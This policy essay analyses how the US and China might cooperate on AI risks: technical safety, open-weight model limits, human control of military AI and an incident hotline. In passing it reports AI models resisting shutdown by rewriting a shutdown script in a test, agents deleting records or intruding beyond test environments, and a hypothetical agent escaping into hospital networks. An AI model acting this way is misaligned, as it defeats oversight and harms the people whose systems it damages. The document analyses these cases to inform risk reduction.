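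*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* uses reasoning rather than data to compare the risks of cooperating with a rival in four areas: verification methods, shared protocols, infrastructure such as testing software, and model evaluation. For each area, it considers whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

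Protocols do well because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluation does worse because methods for getting a model's best performance in a test can also make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. According to the paper, evaluating non-sensitive abilities, such as a model's tendency to produce false content, is much less risky.

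Asking the same questions about the measures against non-state actors gives roughly these answers.

| What one side would tell the other | Help to an attacker | Help to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangerous abilities to test for | Little | Little |
| The test questions, and ways to get a model's best performance | Much | Much |
| General categories of request to refuse | Little | Little |
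| How a company spots fake accounts | Much | Much, especially to a distiller |
| Which DNA sequences to flag | Some, by showing what to disguise | Little |
| An attacker's method, after the company has fixed the flaw | Little, unless others have the same flaw | Some |
| General standards for guarding model weights | Little | Some, by making its own models safer from theft |

The safe exchanges are fairly mundane, but they could change what companies do. A developer that had never tested whether its models could help with virology would learn that it should. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings event in October that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the data it would need do not exist. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic, which largely fits the table.

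Both studies favour work on protecting model weights. However, security good enough to keep out criminals would also keep out spies, and either government may be hoping to steal the other's best models.

### Mundie's trust adjudicator

Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, wants to build the safeguard into AI systems themselves. *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a 2025 New York Times column by Thomas Friedman, describes his proposal. Mundie believes that only AI can regulate AI because human institutions are too slow. Every AI-enabled system that the US and China build would contain a "trust adjudicator", an independent layer that checks each action before the system carries it out, whether a person ordered the action or the system chose it.

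The adjudicator would apply the written law of each country first. Both countries outlaw theft, fraud and murder, and neither would have to adopt the other's laws. Where no law covered an action, the adjudicator would turn to widely shared principles such as honesty and respect for human life, which Mundie calls *doxa*, from the Greek. Mundie and some colleagues tried to teach a language model basic moral reasoning with 200 fables from two countries. Friedman reports that the experiment "showed promise" but gives no results.

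Three working groups, modelled on American–Soviet arms control, would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy. Other countries could join, and any that wanted to trade or connect with the two countries' AI systems would have to comply. Friedman does not specify what information the two countries would exchange. At a minimum, each government would need the adjudicator's design and would want to inspect the code in products it imported.

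The proposal is better suited to regulating trade than to stopping terrorists. Friedman's example is a Chinese artificial hip that uses AI, which he would not let a surgeon implant without an agreement of this kind. An adjudicator might reassure him, but a terrorist does not need access to a market, and anyone with a model on their own computer can run it without the adjudicator. The adjudicator would also have no reliable way to judge a user's purpose.

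Applying each country's law would also involve American engineers in building a censorship tool, because Chinese law restricts political speech. And each government would suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in a component built into every product. Friedman admits that building trust between them "may be impossible".

A later New York Times column, *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), makes a narrower and more practical case. Mundie argues that the two countries deter each other from major cyberattacks because each could switch off the other's power grid, but that this threat does not deter small groups armed with AI agents, which have no grid to lose. American and Chinese companies were the first to build such agents, so Mundie thinks the two countries should lead in controlling who gets them and in building defences.

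This is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos, and it doesn't require agreement on morality. Friedman adds that the governments should work with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. Moonshot, which is not on that list, released Kimi K3 two months later. A fixed list would soon be out of date, and controlling distribution works only until someone publishes an equally capable model.

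### Open-weight models

Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's filters and account checks. Someone who downloads an open-weight model bypasses both, leaving only the model's training to refuse harmful requests. That training is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so further training can undo it. In 2023, researchers did this to several models with only a hundred examples. The developer cannot recall or repair downloaded copies.

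In a test by the research group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test was about loss of control rather than misuse, but it suggests how much such safeguards can matter, and a criminal who downloads a model also runs it without them.

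The cost of hardware offers some protection, since Webster notes that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports a similar argument from an engineer at the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The engineer said that few people could run these models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which could, already has better ones. This argument is reasonable for war between states but less reassuring for criminals, who can rent hardware and need only one working copy.

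Chinese companies release their models' weights for several reasons, many of which stem from a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as America. A company that cannot serve millions of users itself can let others run its model, and developers around the world will improve it. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to published models.

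Reputation is another reason for openness. A Zhipu director said the company had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its online service for developers. Beijing wants poorer countries to build on Chinese models and grow used to Chinese standards. It also values models that its own agencies can run offline, where no foreign provider can cut them off. A limit on misuse would have to preserve most of these benefits.

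#### What Chinese policy now says

In July 2026 Xi called for China to "encourage open source and openness", but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. That month Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their best models (carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). CNAS (2026) noted that the options went as far as barring public release.

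Chinese legal scholars have been proposing tiered rules for AI models. At a meeting convened by a Chinese court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of ordinary open models should only have to register them. Frontier models would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would not normally publish models that bear on core national security.

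In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. The controls would restrict transfers of the technology itself, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had by then completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. Beijing seems mainly to want to keep control of its technology. Still, the distinction between using a model and transferring it suits an agreement on misuse, because a company can enforce safeguards on a service it runs but not on model files it has given away.

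DeepSeek made the same distinction in a policy of 3 December. It still favours open weights, but approving a model for its online service will no longer count as approval to publish the weights. It will compare each new model with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading closed ones. The comparison with downloadable models is sensible, since releasing a weaker one gives attackers little they don't already have. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release raises the level of capability that all the others consider acceptable to release.

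#### Limits that could still work

The mildest limit would be a delay in publishing a model's weights. The developer would at first offer the model only as an online service, let defenders use it to find and repair software flaws, and publish the weights some months later. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, as Lawfare reported. If that gap holds, then between November 2026 and February 2027 open-weight models will become able to do what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. A few more months would help defenders repair software.

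Delay protects much less against biological weapons. For these, the two governments could agree never to allow publication of the weights of models with any of a short list of abilities. The Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed a similar ban on releasing weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Huang would also ban releasing weights that could reveal software flaws, but that part of the ban would soon cover nearly every good programming model. A ban covering only biological weapons would affect few customers, and developers might keep their models outside it by leaving the relevant material out of the training data.

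Controls could also apply to companies that host open models for others. Many criminals will find renting from a host easier than buying hardware, and hosts can check identities and filter requests. Alibaba and Moonshot have begun asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue, so they could add safety conditions to the same contracts. DeepSeek has less leverage because it mostly uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use of a model. A determined group that ran a model on its own machines would avoid these checks.

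Beijing will probably want evidence of danger before it accepts these limits. Webster thinks a demonstration of AI helping to create a pathogen could change minds there, and that Chinese officials may expect the United States to run into serious trouble first, giving them time to react. The United States could therefore do more to persuade Beijing by sharing test results than by making demands, though US officials would have to describe the findings without revealing the method.

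Washington would also have to offer something in return, and it has little to offer. Cheung and Wang find that it has no legal means of controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have exempted them, and the government withdrew even that rule before it took effect. The voluntary testing framework does not cover open models once companies have released them. Unless Congress acts, a shared limit would bind Chinese companies by law and American companies only by their own choice. Beijing would certainly notice that the limit would require very little of the leading American laboratories, which already keep their best models closed.

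## Limits on what the two governments do with AI themselves

If the two governments limited their own use of AI, their armies and intelligence agencies would have to give up things they may want to do. Their only such promises so far concern human control, meaning that a person, not an AI system, must make a given decision. Neither government has promised not to use AI against particular targets, such as hospitals or power grids.

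### What human control can mean

In the strictest version, a person approves each action. A drone may find and follow a tank, but it fires only when an operator tells it to. A looser version is supervision, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships' defensive guns can work this way, because a sailor could not approve each shot at an incoming missile in time. In the loosest version, a person sets rules in advance for what the system may attack, where and for how long, and then leaves it alone. Israel's Harpy drone, which China bought in the 1990s, circles an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects.

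A government that promises only "human control" can claim that any of the three is enough. Neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted a general duty to have a person approve each attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and well-drafted advance rules can meet that standard. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they combined several features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started, so it would apparently accept a weapon that people could switch off.

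### The Lima and Shenzhen promises

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the commitment in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment does not define human control, but the only reading that makes sense here is that a person must approve a launch, since a president would not supervise a machine as it launches missiles. The two leaders also said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly, but this does not prohibit anything specific.

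The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 has no published text. The account of it comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC, in which he described it in three different ways, as Reuters reported: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

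The widest promise would cover a drone's choice of which truck to hit, while the narrowest would cover only the start of a large operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who switched the system on in the morning was involved in everything it did afterwards, without necessarily controlling it.

China does not appear to have confirmed any of the three. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's general call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. The call does not signal a new position because, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026), Xi had already told Trump at the White House in September that the two powers were responsible for keeping the technology under human control.

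The Chinese military did not mention an AI pledge on three occasions in November 2026 when it could have done so. On 26 November, a reporter brought up the summit and asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. Chen Xi, the spokesperson for China's Ministry of National Defense, replied that the two militaries kept up regular exchanges and that China wanted to carry out the leaders' consensus, but did not mention AI, according to the ministry's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). Chen's answer about the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, did not mention AI either. Their working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and Chen's summary of that meeting in the ministry's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026) also does not mention AI.

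Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up joint AI safety rules. Bessent had said before the summit that he wanted to discuss human judgement in command, so the Americans probably raised the subject and took Xi's usual sentence about human control as agreement. Alternatively, Xi may have agreed to more than Beijing published. In either case, a Chinese commander relying only on Xinhua's report would not know of any pledge on military operations.

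A more formal text is unlikely soon. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) described the leaders' positions on the day they met. Nine days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### Two minutes, a lost link and a counterattack

Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and a commander has two minutes to accept or reject the warning. Either choice would keep both promises, because a person would be making the decision. But two minutes is too short to check much, and people tend to follow automated advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick on a monitoring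 task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with none. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Even when a warning system is reliable, most of its alarms can also be false. A hypothetical system might never miss an attack and give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 10,000, it would give about one real alarm and ten false ones in 10,000 days. A commander who trusted its alarms because it was right on 99.9% of days would be mistaken about ten times out of eleven. Any warning system has this problem because real attacks are so rare. An AI system has the further problem that nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train it on.

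The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced such an alarm in September 1983, when the early-warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov thought a real attack would be far larger, so he reported a malfunction. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, not to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union could have given that job to a machine without breaking a promise like the one made in Lima.

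Whether the drone swarm would be allowed depends on which of Bessent's wordings is correct. Suppose a person orders the swarm to attack an airfield, and the enemy then jams the radio link. Nobody can now approve or stop the drones' actions, so the drones have only the rules they were given beforehand. Letting them choose targets would break a promise about "any military decisions", but it would be consistent with a promise only that a human must be involved in launching a major operation, since a human launched the swarm. If the promise is that SI may not be "autonomous for major military actions", the answer depends on whether an attack on one airfield is major.

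A stricter rule could require the drones to turn back when they lose their link to the operator. The enemy could then defeat any swarm by jamming it, so armies would be reluctant to accept the rule. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones with software that finishes an attack after jamming cuts off the operator. The Chinese army is also working on AI-coordinated swarms to overwhelm defences, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Unlike anything in the Lima statement, the rule would require the US and China to give up a military advantage.

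In the last example, a defensive system detects an intrusion and disables the server it came from within seconds. The counterattack may hit the wrong party, because attackers usually work through other people's machines. In July 2026, Hugging Face took several days to learn that its intruder was a set of OpenAI models being tested, and an automatic counterattack could have struck an American company. The damage may also spread. In 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, shut down companies around the world, including a shipping line and a drug maker.

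A cyber counterattack might not count as military. The NSA is part of the US Defense Department, but China's Ministry of State Security, which does much of China's hacking, is a civilian body. A pledge about military decisions could therefore bind the NSA but not the Ministry of State Security.

| Example | Lima statement | Shenzhen, if it covers "any military decisions" | Shenzhen, if it covers only "major" actions |
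|---|---|---|---|
| Two-minute warning | Covers the decision to launch, but not the warning | A hurried "yes" is enough | A hurried "yes" is enough |
| Swarm without a link | Does not apply to conventional weapons | Broken if the drones choose targets | Probably kept if a person ordered the attack |
| Automatic cyber counterattack | Does not apply | Broken if the armed forces run the system | Depends on the damage, which nobody knows beforehand |

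The word "major" could refer to the size of an operation, the importance of its target or its consequences. AI Frontiers reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, using AI to help track and sort them. That is about one every four minutes. Most of those strikes would look minor on their own, even though they were part of a plainly major campaign. If only campaigns count as major, a president could keep the promise by giving one order at the start and leaving every later choice to machines.

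The size of an attack is a poor guide to whether a person should have to approve it, since one missile fired at an aircraft carrier could start a war. The two governments could instead require a person to approve any attack, however small, on the other's territory, ships, aircraft, satellites or nuclear forces. This rule would be easier to apply because a commander would know before launching whether it covered the attack. It would still not settle what happens when a communications link fails.

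### Why the nuclear promise was easy

Neither Biden nor Xi wanted to let a machine decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers argues that they agreed so easily because they "would never have considered" the alternative, since political leaders do not give away the most important decision they may ever face. American policy already called for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Congress put the principle into law in December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting. In China, the power to order a launch belongs to Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only modest evidence, because an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret projects, but it fits what else is known about Chinese command.

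*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links the temptation to automate to a country's confidence in its second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes has more reason to accept a fast but unreliable machine than one that is sure it could retaliate and so has time to wait and check. North Korea and Pakistan might therefore feel the temptation more than the United States. Russia has talked of an unmanned nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. North Korea, Pakistan and Russia took no part in the Lima statement.

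China could come to feel the temptation too. It has about 600 nuclear warheads against some 3,700 in the American arsenal, and it depends partly on mobile launchers and submarines that an enemy would struggle to find. If drones and AI made them easy to track, Beijing might want to respond faster. Tracking them is still difficult, because a launcher can move while the attacker's weapons are on their way, and following a submarine would take many sensors. But the best reason for having made the promise when it required no sacrifice is that a government already afraid of losing its weapons will be much less willing to make it.

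### What Lima leaves out

The Lima statement leaves both countries free to use AI to detect attacks, draw up war plans, recommend responses and search for the other's nuclear weapons. A leader could still make the final decision while relying on AI for both the warning and the list of options.

American policy has gone further than the joint promise. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that a human would stay in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and "informing" would cover early warning. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document in Seoul that called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, though it accepted the narrower Lima wording two months later. The Seoul document covered much else about military AI, so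 China may have had reasons unrelated to nuclear warning for not endorsing it.

There are also good arguments for allowing AI in early warning. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and it could help expose a false alarm. According to the strategic stability article, the danger is greatest soon after an army adopts a new system, when people trust it more than they should. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them. After accidents or disappointments, people may trust a system too little and ignore a correct warning.

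A total ban could therefore do harm, and the commander with two minutes would still satisfy a rule that a person must confirm each warning. It would be more useful for both countries to promise not to treat an AI warning as sufficient by itself. The United States already looks for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, such as radar as well as satellites. The two governments could say publicly, without revealing much, that AI analysis of the same satellite data does not count as a second source.

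Brookings wants to extend the Lima promise to conventional attacks on nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, which could have led to nuclear war. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and secret diplomacy. Brookings argues that an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have ordered the strikes. That is possible, but most of the human advisers favored them too, and Brookings accepts that a very good AI could also have recommended restraint. The history proves little about AI, but the proposal still makes sense because a country whose missiles are under attack may not wait to find out whether the bombs are conventional.

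### Whether the nuclear fears are overstated

AI Frontiers argues that governments and researchers have spent too much effort on the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons. It mentions a widely reported King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That result matters only if a government gives a model that choice or follows its advice blindly. AI Frontiers expects neither and would prefer limits on weapons that give leaders less time to decide.

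It describes three more realistic dangers. Countries may feel less secure as they race to build military AI. Deepfakes, faulty analysis and overconfidence may lead people to misjudge a crisis. New missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around defences could leave less than ten minutes for a nuclear decision, instead of the traditional 15 to 30.

The argument is convincing about launch authority but less convincing as a reason to stop worrying about other uses of AI in nuclear command, because the third danger it describes makes automated warning more attractive. A country with eight minutes to respond will want faster analysis than one with thirty, and its officers will have less time to doubt the result. The Lima promise dealt with the least likely part of the problem. Work on warning systems and on the missiles themselves would do more good, but it would require the two armed forces to discuss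 weapons they now prefer to keep secret.

### Attacks on hospitals, power grids and nuclear command

A stricter limit would bar the two governments from using AI to attack certain targets at all. They already accept part of this in principle. In 2015, American, Chinese and other experts agreed on eleven voluntary UN norms, including the one against letting others launch cyberattacks from a state's territory. Another is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" in breach of its obligations under international law. A third protects the teams that respond to computer emergencies. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms, and a 2021 UN report listed medical facilities, energy and water as examples of critical infrastructure.

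The norms apply whether or not the attacker uses AI. A new deal that banned only "AI-enabled" attacks could weaken them by implying that attacks planned entirely by people were acceptable. Investigators would also have to prove that the attacker had used AI. A better deal would list the targets that are off limits, regardless of the method of attack.

Hospitals would be the easiest target for the two governments to agree not to attack. Neither country would gain much militarily by shutting one down, and both have ratified the Geneva Conventions, which already protect hospitals in wartime. But such an agreement would change little, because most attacks on hospitals' computers come from criminals after money, and it would not stop them.

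Power grids are much harder to rule out as targets because they supply military bases, ports and arms factories. An attack on one can be lawful in war if it meets the usual limits on harm to civilians. The UN norm does not forbid such an attack, since it covers only damage that breaches international law. It also does little to address an intruder who has damaged nothing yet but could cut a city's power on the first day of a war.

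Each government accuses the other of preparing cyberattacks on its infrastructure. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, in some cases staying for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis. Beijing denied it, and a Chinese government computer centre called Volt Typhoon an American invention. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had hinted at responsibility in a private meeting and linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

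That same month, police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province, including energy and water systems. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, whose signals keep power grids, banks and telephone networks synchronised. The Chinese accusations have generally come with less evidence that outsiders could check. But they show that both governments publicly regard such intrusions as wrong, which gives negotiators a place to start.

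Both governments may think they need to be able to threaten each other's infrastructure with cyberattacks. If Mundie is right that each country deters the other from a major cyberattack because it could cut off the other's electricity, a ban on preparing such attacks would remove the deterrent along with the danger. China may also see access to American infrastructure as a way to slow an American response to a war over Taiwan. Neither government is likely to give up this ability for a promise it could not easily check.

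Nuclear command systems are the target most worth protecting. If Beijing or Washington lost contact with its nuclear forces during a crisis, it might assume that an attack had begun. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that an attack on American nuclear command or warning systems could justify a nuclear response. The UN norm on infrastructure was written to protect public services and does not explicitly cover these systems, so a bilateral promise to protect them would add something new.

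Such a promise would be difficult in practice because some satellites and communications networks may serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country that promised to leave all of them alone would have to fight a conventional war without attacking some of its enemy's most useful equipment. Exempting the shared systems would avoid that problem, but attacking them might start the nuclear panic that the promise was meant to prevent. The two governments could begin with systems that serve only nuclear forces, but each would have to identify those systems to the other, and neither will want to give its rival a list of targets.

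### Why spying will stay outside

Both governments want to keep spying, and they have little reason to hide this from each other in a negotiation. After hackers stole the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in June 2015 that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese". He added that American intelligence would have done the same if it could. The cyber agreement that Obama and Xi reached three months later did not restrict this kind of espionage.

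Espionage can make a crisis safer, since a government that can see its rival is not preparing to attack has less reason to attack first. But cyber spies and saboteurs both begin by breaking in, hiding and learning how the system works. An owner who finds an intruder often cannot tell which kind it is, so a deal that allowed spying on power grids would also allow most of the preparation for shutting them down.

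AI makes the distinction less dependable because an agent sent only to copy files might do more. In one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests, a Claude model deleted a real company's records during an unintended intrusion. A similar mistake inside a nuclear command network could look like the start of a war, and the sending government might not know what its agent had done.

The two governments might therefore accept a limit on how they spy even if they refuse to limit spying itself. They could promise not to send autonomous AI agents into each other's nuclear command systems, and to have a person approve any cyber operation meant to destroy or disable something. Each could still use human spies and hackers, and could still attack. Each would have a selfish reason to comply, since a runaway agent could bring retaliation on the country that sent it. The approval requirement would forbid the automatic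 counterattack that the Lima statement does not cover and the Shenzhen understanding may or may not cover. It would not stop a person from approving an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

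## A direct channel for reporting AI incidents

The victim of a cyberattack rarely knows at first who is behind it or whether anyone intended it. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 could help with that. As Bessent has described it, either government could use the channel to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own AI models. He said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, as Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

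Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. Many of the incidents it covers would not be misuse. But a runaway AI agent can leave much the same traces as a foreign spy agency, and a government that mistakes the agent's activity for espionage may retaliate.

### What the governments have not published

By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has given no deadline for a warning, and it is unclear whether sending one would be compulsory. Neither side appears to have announced that the channel is working.

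The threshold is probably the hardest of these to settle. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the American proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) noted that the two sides had not settled who would decide whether a threat was that serious. Beijing wanted equal treatment, so that Washington could not set the definition alone.

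Christopher LaRoche made a related criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which EconoTimes summarised. LaRoche argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Even a perfectly reliable line would not solve this problem. For example, a duty officer who learns that an AI agent has left its test environment would still need criteria for deciding whether to alert a minister.

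A near miss in spring 2026 shows why the definition of an AI incident matters. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) relays CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review found the mistake.

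Beijing would probably call this an AI incident. Washington could answer that the mistake had harmed nobody. The US government could hardly have reported the case without revealing that it was spying on the ship's paperwork. Wang pointed out that CNN broke the story two days before the New York talks, but neither government has linked the story to the talks, and the idea of an AI hotline was already more than two years old.

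### The proposals

Christian Ruhl, who managed a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed a US–China hotline for AI incidents in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published on the website Lawfare about three weeks after the Geneva talks of 2024. He took two American–Soviet agreements as models. The first created the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963. In the second, signed in 1971, each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Ruhl wanted an AI version of both, with a new or existing line and a written promise about what to report on it.

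In one of Ruhl's two examples, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States wants the Chinese army to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is amassing resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Ruhl also suggested giving notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons, but this would reveal commercial and military plans, so including it at the start could easily make the whole proposal fail.

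*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* sets out the most detailed design. Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote it after the Beijing summit of May 2026. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. Their channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts. The two governments would discuss attacks that one blames on the other outside this channel.

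Under one proposal, the State Department would run the American end of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier AI developers. China's Foreign Ministry and internet regulator would run the Chinese end. Bessent and He Lifeng would have to bring these bodies into their talks.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline instead, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang fears that automated cyber systems could escalate an exchange before people can intervene. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts. The countries could have both kinds of channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would adapt existing defence communication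 lines for military AI in the physical world. The two countries would handle the rest through a standing dialogue, where they would agree on definitions and review incidents afterwards.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published the paper as the September summit ended. In May, *Ahead of Beijing*, by Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, had presented loss of control over AI as a danger on which the two countries could cooperate. An expert interviewed for the institute's *CATALINK China* (2024) said that Beijing favours private, direct, bilateral messages when it fears escalation, and uses multilateral forums for publicity. A private channel between the two governments would suit that preference better than a public register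 of incidents.

### An agent in the hospitals

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a practice network on a Friday evening in California. The agent escapes to the internet through a faulty connection and breaks into a company in Chengdu, where it is already Saturday morning. The company runs patient records for 40 hospitals. This case is invented but plausible. EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for Medicare statistics during an exercise in June 2026.

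| Hours after the escape | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows | What a message could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing; the laboratory's staff have gone home | Nothing yet |
| 3 | Records have failed at 12 hospitals, and nobody has demanded a ransom | Nothing | Little, because Beijing does not know whom to ask |
| 7 | The intruder is using rented servers in the United States | Nothing | A question from Beijing could lead Washington to the laboratory |
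| 11 | Hospitals are turning ambulances away, and some officials suspect the NSA | Nothing; an engineer at the laboratory has just stopped the agent but doesn't know where it has been | A question could still speed up the laboratory's search |
| 15 | The intrusion has stopped for no visible reason | The laboratory has reported the escape and handed over the agent's logs | A warning could explain the cause and help the hospitals recover |
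| 24 | Leaders are discussing how to respond | Officials and lawyers are still arguing over the wording | A first warning now could look like an excuse |

At hour 7, Beijing has the server addresses and Washington does not know anything is wrong, so the first useful message would come from the victim. Bessent has described a line for each country to warn the other about its own models, but the victim often knows first, as Hugging Face did in July. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings.

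Beijing might not ask, because asking would reveal how far its investigators could trace an attack and which hospitals had weak defences. If the NSA was responsible, asking would also tell the Americans that China had found them. A Chinese official on duty on a Saturday would probably need a superior's permission to contact a foreign government.

Washington might say nothing at hour 15. The laboratory's lawyers would worry about lawsuits, the White House would not want to give Beijing a propaganda victory, and some officials would hope the Chinese never found the source. A report might also reveal a software flaw that American spies were using. These reasons weaken as Chinese investigators learn more on their own, but by then a warning would help the hospitals much less.

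If Washington reports the escape, Beijing may not believe it was an accident, since an American spy agency caught in Chinese hospitals' computer systems would say the same thing. Washington could make the claim more credible by including facts that Beijing can check, such as the time of each login, and by handing over whatever the hospitals need to get back into their systems. A saboteur would be unlikely to do that while the sabotage was still useful. Beijing might still suspect that the agent was an escaped weapon rather than a product under test, but it would have less reason to strike back if its hospitals were recovering.

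If the roles were reversed, the delay would probably be longer, because a warning from a Chinese laboratory might have to pass through China's top leadership before it reached Washington. If someone in a third country had run the agent on a downloaded open-weight model, neither government would have a laboratory to question, but they could still compare their findings.

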